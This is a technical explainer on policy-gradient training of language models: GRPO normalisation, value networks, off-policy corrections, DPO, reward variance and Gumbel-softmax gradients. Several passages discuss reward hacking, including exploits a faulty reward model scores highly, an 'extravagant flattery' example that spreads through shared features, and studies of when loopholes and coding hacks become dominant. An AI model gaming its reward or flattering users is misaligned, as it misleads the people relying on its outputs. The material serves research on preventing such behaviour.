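PPO's baseline comes from the value network, usually another language model with a scalar head. At each token, it predicts the reward that the completion will get, given the text so far. The baseline can therefore change within a completion, rising after a promising start and falling after a mistake. The network learns by minimising the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that follow.

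### RLOO and GRPO: comparing completions of one prompt

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) needs no value network, because its baseline is the average reward of the other completions for the same prompt. For $K$ completions with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_K$, the advantage is

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) subtracts the average of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

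$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}$$

RLOO and GRPO both give every token in a completion the same advantage. GRPO also keeps PPO's ratio and clipping. Without the division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, GRPO's advantage is RLOO's multiplied by $(K-1)/K$, a constant factor that a change in the learning rate can cancel. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out this division.

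*DeepSeekMath* gives two reasons for dropping the value network. It is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train to be accurate at every token when only the last token receives a reward. Subtracting the group's average reward also removes the arbitrary constant that training the reward model on comparisons leaves in each prompt's scores.

### A group of eight

Dividing by the standard deviation has a large effect when one completion stands out. Suppose seven of eight completions get the same score and the eighth beats them by $d$ points. The group's average is $d/8$ above the seven equal scores, so the best completion is $7d/8$ above average and each of the others is $d/8$ below. The standard deviation is

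$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{8}\left[\left(\frac{7d}{8}\right)^2 + 7\left(\frac{d}{8}\right)^2\right]} = \frac{\sqrt{7}}{8}\,d$$

GRPO divides $7d/8$ by this standard deviation, so the best completion's advantage is $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$ however large its lead $d$ is. Under RLOO, its advantage is $d$.

| Lead of the best completion | RLOO: best completion | RLOO: each of the others | GRPO: best completion | GRPO: each of the others |
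|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.0014 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.14 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | −143 | 2.65 | −0.38 |

These figures ignore the small constant that implementations add to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Some code, including Lambert's, also divides by 7 instead of 8 when it averages the squared deviations, which lowers 2.65 to 2.47. With that convention, *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) proves that a normalised advantage can't fall below $-(K-1)/\sqrt{K}$, however low the reward. A penalty of 1,000 points therefore lowers a completion's advantage only slightly more than a penalty of 10.

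Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as GRPO does, limits the damage when a reward model wrongly gives one completion an enormous score, which would dominate the batch in plain RLOO. But it also magnifies meaningless differences. If eight answers are equally good and one scores 0.01 higher by chance, GRPO reinforces that answer as strongly as one that is really better.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes each reward as true quality plus noise, and points out that GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation amplifies the noise when the completions are of similar quality. Removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of the policy's answers with a Bradley–Terry reward model, but made little difference when the rewards were sparse and noise-free. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes the same problem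 in image generation, where reward models often give similar images nearly identical scores, and links it to reward hacking.

The division can also change what the policy learns. In *AlphaBet* (2026), a language model forecast events and earned rewards for accurate probabilities. With the division, its probabilities became too extreme, although the outcome it rated most likely was correct about as often as without it. But removing the division has a drawback, because it gives less weight to hard prompts on which only one or two completions succeed.

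### One score for thousands of tokens

If a 2,000-token solution fails because of one arithmetic slip, RLOO and GRPO lower the probability of all 2,000 tokens, including the correct ones. The correct steps regain probability only if they also appear in solutions that score well, and it takes many samples for these opposing updates to average out. Working out which tokens caused the success or failure is called credit assignment.

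PPO uses the value network for this. Let $V_t$ be the predicted reward just before token $t$, and let $r_t$ be the reward for that token, which is zero until the end if we ignore the KL penalty. The change in the prediction is $\delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$, with $V$ set to zero after the last token. Generalised advantage estimation adds up the current and later changes:

$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

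The setting $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1 and is commonly 0.95. Suppose a completion has three sentences, each treated as one token for simplicity. The value network predicts a score of 0.5 from the prompt alone, 0.6 after the first sentence and 0.1 after the second, which contains an error. The final score is 0.1.

| Method | First sentence | Second sentence (the error) | Third sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
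| One baseline of 0.5 for the whole completion | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Value network, $\lambda = 1$ | −0.40 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Value network, $\lambda = 0.95$ | −0.375 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Value network, $\lambda = 0$ | +0.10 | −0.50 | 0 |

With $\lambda = 0$, only the sentence with the error is penalized, but this depends on the value network being right. If it had missed the error in the second sentence, the third would have been penalized instead. With $\lambda = 1$, the actual reward replaces all the later predictions, so the network's mistakes add no bias, but the estimate is noisier. Ahmadian and colleagues compared four settings of $\lambda$ in training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on dialogue. The reward was highest at $\lambda = 1$ and fell steadily as $\lambda$ decreased, so the network's errors apparently did more harm than the noise.

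A process reward model can also locate an error. *DeepSeekMath* adapts GRPO to such models by normalising all the step scores in a group, then setting each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. If the three steps of a solution have normalised scores of 0.8, −1.2 and −0.6, their tokens get advantages of −1.0, −1.8 and −0.6. The correct first step still gets a negative advantage, but it is less negative than that of the second step, which contains the error.

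GRPO's original formula also divides each completion's loss by its number of tokens, so each token in a longer completion gets less weight. With an advantage of −0.38, each token of a 100-token answer gets a weight of −0.0038, while each token of a 1,000-token answer gets −0.00038. GRPO therefore discourages long bad answers less per token than short ones, which can lead the policy to produce overly long answers. The score-function derivation contains no such division. The DAPO method divides by the total number of tokens in the batch instead, and Dr. GRPO divides by a fixed constant.

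The mask that excludes tool output from the loss should also exclude it from the token count used to normalize the loss. Otherwise, a long web page would reduce the weight of every token the policy wrote in that rollout.

### When the sampling policy and the trained policy differ

Taking several gradient steps per batch is one reason the policy being updated can differ from the one that generated the completions. Another is running generation and training at the same time, since the policy may go through several updates while a long completion is still in progress. Even with identical parameters, the generation and training systems usually run different software, often at different numerical precision, and so give slightly different probabilities.

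Small differences in token probability compound over long completions. If the training software gives every token a probability 0.1% higher than the generation software does, a 1,000-token completion is 2.7 times as likely under the training software, and a 10,000-token completion is about 22,000 times as likely.

*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) tested GRPO with increasing numbers of gradient steps per batch. More steps raised the reward faster at first, but training became unstable, and most of the Qwen2.5 models collapsed at eight steps or more. Ahmadian and colleagues found clipping unnecessary, but their policies stayed close to the ones that generated the data, so the two results are consistent.

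PPO's clip restricts rare tokens far more than common ones. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the upper limit at 0.012, while a token with a probability of 0.90 can never reach it. This can stop the policy from learning an important reasoning step that it rarely takes. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes DPPO, which limits the absolute change in probability instead. In training against a learned reward model, DPPO raised the reward faster and further than GRPO on both chat models tested.

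Lambert lists the corrections now in use, with their default limits:

| Correction | What it compares | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated importance sampling | Each token's probability in the training and generation software | Multiplies the token's gradient by the ratio, up to a maximum of 2 |
| IcePop | The same ratio | Drops tokens with a ratio below 0.5 or above 5 |
| CISPO | Each token's probability under the updated and old policies | Limits the ratio but keeps every token's gradient |
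| GSPO | The geometric mean of a completion's token ratios | Clips whole completions, with limits of 0.9997 and 1.0004 |
| DPPO | The absolute difference between the two probabilities | Drops a token that has already moved more than 0.2 in the desired direction |

Truncated importance sampling can be combined with PPO or GRPO. The PPO ratio then corrects for the gradient steps, and the truncated ratio corrects for the difference in software.

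*Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) takes another approach, based on the fact that the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero only if the samples come from the policy being updated. Suppose that policy gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60, but the generation software samples it 62% of the time. The gradient with respect to the logit of "Yes" is +0.4 for each "Yes" and −0.6 for each "No", so it averages 0.62 × 0.4 − 0.38 × 0.6 = 0.02 instead of zero. Multiplied by the average advantage, this bias moves the logit regardless of which answer is better.

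Group baselines don't remove this push. They make the advantages average zero over a group of whole completions, but after a good opening the average advantage is still positive. Score centering calculates the unwanted average at each token and subtracts it. Storing the generation software's probabilities for the entire vocabulary would take too much space, so the method keeps only those of the most likely tokens and approximates the rest. On an arithmetic puzzle and a set of maths problems, Marek and Ryabinin found that score centering matched or outperformed importance-sampling corrections, and that combining the two could help further.

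Lambert writes that many leading labs have quietly reported using score centering. *s$^3$* (2026) describes a full system that combines it with IcePop. Generation runs mostly at 8-bit precision and training at 16-bit, and the completions can come from a policy up to four updates old. The system includes score centering because dropping tokens introduces a bias that builds up during training.

### Evidence on the choice of method

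By early 2024 PPO was the standard method for training against a reward model. Ahmadian and colleagues argued that it was needlessly complicated for language models. PPO was designed for policies that start out random, whose gradient estimates vary widely. A pretrained language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens, so they expected simple REINFORCE to be stable enough. They tested this on Reddit summaries and dialogue, measuring how often GPT-4 preferred each method's output to a reference answer.

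| Method | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four completions per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

The result helped make the case for simpler methods, but it is weaker evidence against PPO than it looks. On dialogue with Llama, PPO's answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO. Such short answers suggest PPO was poorly tuned or was raising its reward in an odd way. The study also used GPT-4 instead of human judges and didn't measure over-optimisation.

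Later comparisons haven't produced a consistent ranking. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) trained search agents and found REINFORCE the most accurate overall, while GRPO often collapsed. PPO did better than GRPO on questions that needed one search step but worse on those that needed several. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), PPO and GRPO earned almost equal rewards on an arithmetic puzzle after 250 steps (0.567 and 0.575). Both studies used small Qwen2.5 models on questions with known answers, so they are weak evidence about noisy learned rewards. The tests of GRPO's division by the standard deviation are more relevant to those.

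### Why not train directly on the preferences?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids both the reward model and the sampling. It starts from a mathematical result about the usual objective, reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. The best possible policy gives each completion a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Rearranging this gives the reward as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, which leaves a loss that depends only on the policy:

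$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\right)$$

Backpropagation can minimise this directly because the completions come from the dataset. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why anyone should then use a reward model, since it learns from the same preferences and scoring new samples with it adds no information about what people prefer. They prove that both methods produce the same policy if optimisation is perfect and the policy and the reward model can represent the same set of reward functions.

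The two routes gave different results when Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. Both used the DPO loss, so only the data differed. The offline version trained on human preference pairs. The online version generated 25 summaries per post, ranked them with a reward model trained on the same pairs, and used the best and worst as a new pair. GPT-4o judged the online version's summaries better, and the lead stayed at 10 to 12 percentage points as the amount of preference data changed. Online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without new human labels.

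Several obvious explanations for the advantage of online training didn't fit. Both versions used the same regularisation and took the same number of gradient steps. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, which counts against the idea that extra samples make optimisation easier. Online training still helped when all the preference data came from a single policy, so its advantage didn't depend on the reward model learning from more varied data.

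The remaining explanation is that judging an answer is often simpler than writing one. In Swamy and colleagues' example of a maze, a reward model only needs to check that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but a policy has to choose the right turn at every point. A simple reward model takes fewer examples to learn. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are best according to some simple reward model, while DPO has to search among all policies.

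If this is right, online training's advantage should disappear when judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this with two-word summaries, where online training gained at most about one percentage point. When they instead replaced the preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a human-written summary, online training gained nothing. Judging accurately by ROUGE-L requires the human-written summary, and a policy that had that summary could simply copy it.

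These tests support the explanation, but only for summarisation with fairly small models. Because the online version used the DPO loss, they are evidence for training on fresh samples scored by a reward model, not for policy gradients in particular. The choice of algorithm still matters. In Ahmadian and colleagues' dialogue tests, DPO did better than PPO but worse than RLOO.

### Methods in published recipes

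InstructGPT used PPO. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, trains on about a million preference pairs and uses reinforcement learning only on about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) uses GRPO, mainly to avoid the memory and computation that a value network requires. Most of its reinforcement learning relies on checkable answers, but the final stage adds reward models trained on general preferences. RLOO is also used with learned reward models, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* used it as the standard baseline.

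In several 2026 recipes, developers use extensive reinforcement learning to train separate copies of a model as specialists in different domains. They then train a single model on its own outputs to match the specialists' token probabilities. Lambert reports that Kimi K3 combines nine specialists, and that DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra each combine more than ten. GLM-5 goes through three stages of reinforcement learning before this step. The developers of ChatGPT and Claude haven't published full recipes, so outsiders can't say which policy-gradient method they use with learned reward models.

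## Which completions gain probability, and how fast

PPO, RLOO and GRPO compute advantages differently, but all raise the probability of completions with a positive advantage. How fast it rises also depends on how likely the completion already is. As in the earlier example with three completions, if each completion has its own logit, the exact gradient for that logit is $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,A(y)$, the completion's probability times its advantage over the policy's average reward. A completion with probability 0.001 and an advantage of 1 therefore has the same logit gradient as one with probability 0.1 and an advantage of 0.01. Low probability reduces the gradient because the policy seldom samples the completion, although when it does, the update raises the logit by nearly the full advantage.

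Learning to give a rare answer can therefore be very slow. Suppose a policy has two possible answers, a wrong one that scores 0 and a right one that scores 1. Training time here is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, with steps small enough that the policy changes smoothly. If the right answer starts with a probability of 0.001, it takes about 506 units of time to reach one half, including 452 to reach 1%. If it starts at one in a million, it takes about 500,000 units. Supervised training on the right answer takes about 4 units in the first case and 7 in the second, because its gradient doesn't shrink when the answer is rare.

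### When all the likely completions score alike

The push also disappears when the advantages are close to zero. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a limit on the size of the gradient for a single prompt:

$$\lVert \nabla_\theta J \rVert \le 6\,L\,\gamma\,\sigma^{2/3}$$

Here $L$ is the length of the completion in tokens, $\gamma$ measures how strongly the parameters can move the logits, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's own completions. If $\sigma$ falls by a factor of 1,000, the limit falls by a factor of 100. The average reward doesn't appear in the formula. The gradient vanishes when all the likely completions have the same reward, whether it is high or low.

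Razin and colleagues looked for such prompts in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using two small models, GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the datasets had many prompts where the reward was low on average and hardly varied. In one of these, the task was to answer questions about a passage, but the pretrained model often continued the text instead, so nearly everything it wrote scored equally badly. Training with PPO changed the rewards on these prompts much less than on others.

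Poor exploration could also explain this, since a policy that never samples a good answer can't learn from it. To rule that out, Razin and colleagues ran small classification tasks in which they could compute the exact gradient over every possible label. They first trained each network to spread its probability over several labels, then rewarded a label outside that set for some examples. Policy gradients still failed to reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, while supervised training did so quickly.

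On the text datasets, a short supervised phase helped, but raising the learning rate, raising the sampling temperature, and adding a bonus for varied output did not. On the question-answering dataset, supervised training on 1% of the prompts, for 40% of the usual number of steps, let the later policy-gradient training reach 96% of the reward it reached after a full supervised phase. This helps explain why developers usually fine-tune a model on demonstrations before they use a reward model.

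The Adam optimiser rescales the gradient for the whole batch, so prompts whose completions get similar rewards still contribute little to the update compared with other prompts. GRPO's normalisation rescales each prompt separately, which can help, but not when every sampled completion gets the same score.

### Why a more accurate reward model can be slower to train with

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs of completions that it ranks in the right order. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, argue that this leaves out something important, which they call reward variance:

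$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

Reward variance is half the average squared difference between the scores of two completions drawn from the policy. It differs from the variance of the gradient estimate, which a baseline is meant to reduce. Low reward variance slows training even when the gradient is exact.

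Their main theorem gives a minimum time for the average reward to rise by any fixed amount. This minimum is inversely proportional to the cube root of the reward variance, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes it ten times longer. The result applies to the true reward as well as to the score used in training. The proof shows that when the variance is small, the higher derivatives are small as well as the gradient, because a gradient that starts small could otherwise grow quickly.

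Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while variance depends on the gaps between them. For example, a policy might produce A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, where C is best and A is worst. A reward model that scores them 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 ranks every pair correctly, but C's push is only 0.00015. A second reward model scores them 0.2, 0.1 and 1.0, which puts A and B in the wrong order, but C's push is 0.075, or 500 times stronger.

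Multiplying every score by a constant greater than 1 would also raise the variance, so Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. A reward model can still have low variance on that scale if it gives similar scores to the completions the policy usually produces, even if it gives very different scores to the ones the policy rarely produces.

They tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with RLOO, using ArmoRM, a strong existing reward model, as a stand-in for the true reward. They trained five reward models on pairs labelled by ArmoRM, varying the share of prompts whose pairs came from the policy rather than from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They made a sixth by squeezing the true reward's scores closer together without changing their order.

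| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's completions | Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward with scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

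The squeezed reward model was perfectly accurate, but it raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models. After one pass over the prompts, the correlation between reward variance and the gain in true reward was 0.83. The correlation between accuracy and the gain was −0.28 when accuracy was measured on the policy's completions and −0.51 on UltraFeedback pairs. These correlations come from only six reward models, one of them built to be accurate and slow, so the negative ones don't show that accuracy is harmful in general. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, 0.94.

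For the first couple of passes, training on an imperfect reward model worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and could start to fall. Higher reward variance speeds up the learning of whatever the reward model scores highly, including outputs it scores highly by mistake. In a second experiment with several policies and four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward didn't rise to match. The best reward model also differed between policies.

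### Errors on completions the policy rarely produces

Reward variance is a single number for all of a policy's completions. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, instead ask what happens when the reward model is wrong about particular ones. Their proofs cover a single prompt, with exact gradients and very small steps. They also assume a linear softmax policy, which describes each completion $y$ by a fixed list of numbers, its feature vector $\phi(y)$, and computes its logit as a weighted sum of those numbers. Training changes only the weights. Each logit then changes at the rate

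$$\frac{dz_y}{dt} = \pi(y)A(y)\,\lVert\phi(y)\rVert^2 + \sum_{y' \neq y} \pi(y')A(y')\,\langle\phi(y'),\phi(y)\rangle$$

The first term is the completion's effect on its own logit. The second is the effect of all the other completions, which raise or lower that logit depending on how similar their features are to this completion's. In a real language model the features themselves change during training, and what the model learns on one prompt affects its answers to others.

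When the reward model scores a completion below the policy's average, that completion's own contribution to the update lowers its probability, however far below average the score is. An error in such a score therefore does little harm unless the completion is actually one of the best.

Errors on very unlikely completions, even large ones, also have little effect at first. Suppose the policy's average score is about 0.4 and the reward model gives 10 to a worthless completion, an advantage of about 9.6. If this exploit has a probability of one in a million, its push is about 0.00001, and it has roughly a 10% chance of appearing in 100,000 rollouts. At one in a thousand, the push is about 0.01 and it appears about 100 times.

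The push of 0.00001 is an average over different outcomes. In about nine out of ten runs of that length, the policy never produces the exploit, so it learns nothing about it. In the others, it produces the exploit, usually once, and gets a large update towards it. GRPO's normalisation would reduce that update by cutting the advantage from 9.6 to about 2.6 in a group of eight. Two runs with the same reward model can therefore turn out differently by chance.

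Shang and colleagues proved that rare errors have little effect even with exact gradients, which take every completion into account. They compared a policy trained on the true reward with one trained on a reward that is wrong only for some set of completions. The two policies stay within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each other up to time $T$ if the initial probability of that set is at most

$$\frac{2\,\varepsilon}{\Delta\,e^{10B^2T}}$$

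where $\Delta$ is the largest error and $B$ is the length of the longest feature vector. The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of completions.

The condition becomes exponentially stricter as training goes on. With $\Delta = 1$, $B = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the initial probability must be below about one in a million for $T = 1$ and below about four in 100 billion for $T = 2$. In the two-answer example, a right answer that started at probability 0.001 needed 506 units of time to become common. The theorem therefore covers early training and doesn't show that a rare exploit stays harmless in a long run.

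The condition is so strict because the proof allows for similar completions raising one another's probability. Suppose the exploit is extravagant flattery with a probability of one in a million, and the policy already writes mildly flattering answers 10% of the time, with an advantage of 0.5. If the two have a feature overlap of 0.3, the mild answers push the exploit's logit up by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.015. That is over 1,500 times the exploit's own push, and it happens even if the policy has never produced the exploit. If the exploit shares no features with the completions that are gaining probability, it can rise only by its own push, which takes far longer.

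In experiments, how rarely a policy produces exploitable answers affects whether exploitation spreads, but other factors matter too. In one run of *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a policy produced only five answers of the exploitable kind in 76,800 samples, and exploitation never became common. On coding tasks, *SimHack* (2026) found that a higher initial rate of hacking didn't always lead to hacking becoming dominant sooner. The timing also depended on the training recipe and varied between repeated runs.

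### Mediocre completions can hold back better ones

A fairly good completion that is already common can get a much stronger push than the best one. Shang and colleagues ran small simulations with five completions. In one simulation, the best completion started with a probability of 0.05, a mediocre one with 0.50 and three bad ones with 0.15 each. The table shows the first push on each logit, both with the true rewards and with a reward model that wrongly scores the mediocre completion as low as the bad ones.

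| Completion | Probability | True reward | Push with the true reward | Push if the mediocre one scores −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.05 | 1 | +0.050 | +0.095 |
| Mediocre | 0.50 | 0.8 | +0.400 | −0.050 |
| Each bad one | 0.15 | −1 | −0.150 | −0.015 |

Probabilities must add up to 1, so a completion gains probability only if its push is above the probability-weighted average push. With the true reward, that average is 0.135. The best completion's push is 0.050, so its probability falls at first even though its logit is rising. With the wrong score for the mediocre completion, the average is −0.027, and the best completion gains probability from the start.

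The delay gets worse once the mediocre completion dominates. If the policy gives the mediocre completion 99% probability and the best one 1%, the average reward is 0.802 and the best completion's push is only about 0.002. In the simulations, the policy stayed on the mediocre completion for a long time. The delay was longer when the best completion started with a lower probability. Having the reward model incorrectly score the mediocre completion at −1 removed the delay.

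Shang and colleagues proved that the time lost in this way can be arbitrarily long if the best completion is rare enough. If $p$ is its starting probability, training on the true reward takes time of at least order $p^{-14/13}$, while training with the helpful error takes at most order $p^{-1}$. Because these exponents are close, the guaranteed slowdown for a completion that starts at one in a million is only about threefold, ignoring constants. The theorem also assumes that the mediocre completion starts with nearly 90% of the probability, though the simulations also show a delay when it starts at 50%.

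This result also shows that initial reward variance does not always predict how fast a policy learns. In the example, the initial variance is 0.82 with the true reward and 0.19 with the error, yet the policy learns faster with the error. The variance under the true reward collapses later, as the policy settles on the mediocre completion, so measuring variance only at the start of training would miss the collapse.

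Earlier work had found that the starting probabilities matter. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) compared two policies that each gave 94% of their probability to one action. The policy that gave the best action 5% and a second-rate action 1% learned quickly. The policy that gave the best action 1% and the second-rate action 5% moved towards the second-rate action first. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, propose weighting each sample's update by its advantage times its surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of its probability. This gives rare successes more weight and helped a small image-classification network recover faster from a bad start. With a faulty reward model, though, it would presumably also give rare exploits more weight.

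Whether a mediocre completion delays learning the best one also depends on how similar their features are. The proof of the delay assumes that the completions have nothing in common. If the two have opposed features, the delay is longer, and the policy may never reach the best completion. If they are similar, raising the probability of the mediocre one also raises that of the best one, and the delay can disappear. When they are very similar, giving the mediocre one a low score is harmful because it also keeps the probability of the best one down. A mediocre solution to a maths problem may share most of its steps with a good one, so a reward model that marks down mediocre work won't always help.

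### Partial credit

By the same reasoning, a middling score for a bad completion can keep the policy producing it for a long time, even if the score is too low for the policy to converge on it. Partial credit is one practical case. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts that added two requirements, such as starting the response with a verb and starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each requirement met. The other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise.

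When the policy already met one requirement much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one. With the all-or-nothing reward, the policy learned both in roughly half the runs and neither in the rest, since success depended on sampling enough fully correct answers. When the two requirements were about equally easy at the start, both rewards tended to work. With some other pairs of unequal difficulty, the policy learned both quickly from partial credit, so the initial probabilities alone don't determine whether partial credit will work.

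### Counting only the errors that matter

If some errors are harmless, a measure of reward-model quality should ignore them. Shang and colleagues propose a harm-aware accuracy. Standard accuracy counts a pair as correct if the rejected completion scores below the chosen one. The harm-aware version also accepts the pair if the rejected completion scores below the policy's own average $\bar V$ for that prompt, estimated from ten samples:

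$$r(x,y_{\text{rejected}}) < \max\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}),\ \bar V\big)$$

They trained four language models with RLOO, each with 13 different reward models, and again used ArmoRM as the true reward. The table gives the Spearman correlation, calculated from their published results, between each measure and the gain in true reward. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, and 0 means they have no relation.

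| Language model | Standard accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.12 | about 0.4 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.19 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The new measure clearly helped with the two Llama models and made almost no difference with the other two. For Qwen, the two measures gave nearly the same values because the untrained model's own answers scored too low for the exemption to apply often. With only 13 reward models, all these correlations are imprecise. Shang and colleagues also gave more weight to completions the policy was likely to write, but this didn't help consistently. Both measures were much worse predictors when computed on pairs from RewardBench2, a general benchmark, instead of on the training prompts.

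These measures can fail to predict how well a reward model will work in training, as internlm2-1_8b-reward shows. Its standard accuracy was 82.8%, around the middle of the 13 reward models. Training OLMo with it raised the true reward by 0.281, the largest gain from any of them. Training the 1-billion-parameter Llama model with it lowered the true reward by 1.945, and a GPT-4 judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's only 0.9% of the time. This happened even though the reward model's harm-aware accuracy for that Llama model was 85.0%.

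## Ways to pass the reward model's gradient through text

Policy gradients learn slowly from rare completions because a completion's score affects training only after the policy samples it. The reward model's gradient might help because it also estimates the effect of changes to the text that the policy has never tried. Using this gradient in training requires replacing the sampling step with a smooth approximation, at least while computing the gradient.

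### Gumbel noise, soft tokens and the straight-through trick

A common replacement is the Gumbel-softmax, which researchers used in 2016 to train text generators against a discriminator. *GRADE* (Nel, 2026) used it to train a language model against a reward model. The Gumbel-softmax builds on a method for sampling a token. For every token $i$ in the vocabulary, the software draws a random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1, turns it into Gumbel noise $g_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$, and adds the noise to the token's logit $\ell_i$. It then outputs the token with the largest total, so it selects each token with exactly its softmax probability.

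All the randomness now comes from noise that doesn't depend on the policy's parameters, just as it did when we wrote a normally distributed output as $x = \mu + z$. But picking the largest total is still an abrupt choice, so the Gumbel-softmax replaces it with a smooth one:

$$\tilde y_i = \frac{\exp\big((\ell_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\ell_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

The result is a soft token, a list of weights that add up to 1. The temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the weights are spread, from almost all on one token when $\tau$ is low to nearly equal when it is high.

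The policy that answers "Yes" with probability 0.6 and "No" with probability 0.4 can have logits log 0.6 = −0.51 and log 0.4 = −0.92. If the noise is 0.3 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No", the totals are −0.21 and −0.72, so ordinary sampling would output "Yes". The soft token gives "Yes" a weight of 0.56 at temperature 2, 0.62 at temperature 1, and 0.99 at temperature 0.1. These weights change smoothly with the logits.

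A language model takes embeddings as input, so the software computes a weighted sum of the token embeddings and feeds this soft embedding back into the policy as the input for the next position. After the last position, the reward model scores the whole sequence of soft tokens, blending embeddings from its own table in the same way. Every step from the policy's parameters to the score is differentiable, so ordinary backpropagation works.

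Both networks learned from real tokens, so they can behave oddly on blends. The two reward models from earlier agree on the real answers, scoring "No" at −1 and "Yes" at 2, where a one-number embedding $e$ is 0 for "No" and 1 for "Yes". At a temperature of 1, the soft embedding in the example is 0.62. The straight-line reward model, $3e - 1$, gives it 0.87, which is between the two real scores. The curved one, $-1 + 13e - 10e^2$, gives it 3.2, which is higher than both. Training against the curved model would then favour a blend that the policy can't output when it writes ordinary text.

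The straight-through trick avoids scoring blends. It feeds real tokens forwards but sends the gradient back through the soft ones:

$$y^{\text{ST}} = y^{\text{hard}} - \text{sg}(\tilde y) + \tilde y$$

Here $y^{\text{hard}}$ is the sampled token, written as a weight of 1 for that token and 0 for all others, and sg makes the software treat what is inside the brackets as a constant. The two copies of $\tilde y$ cancel, so the reward model scores ordinary text. But only the last copy has a derivative, so the gradient flows back as if the soft token had been the input.

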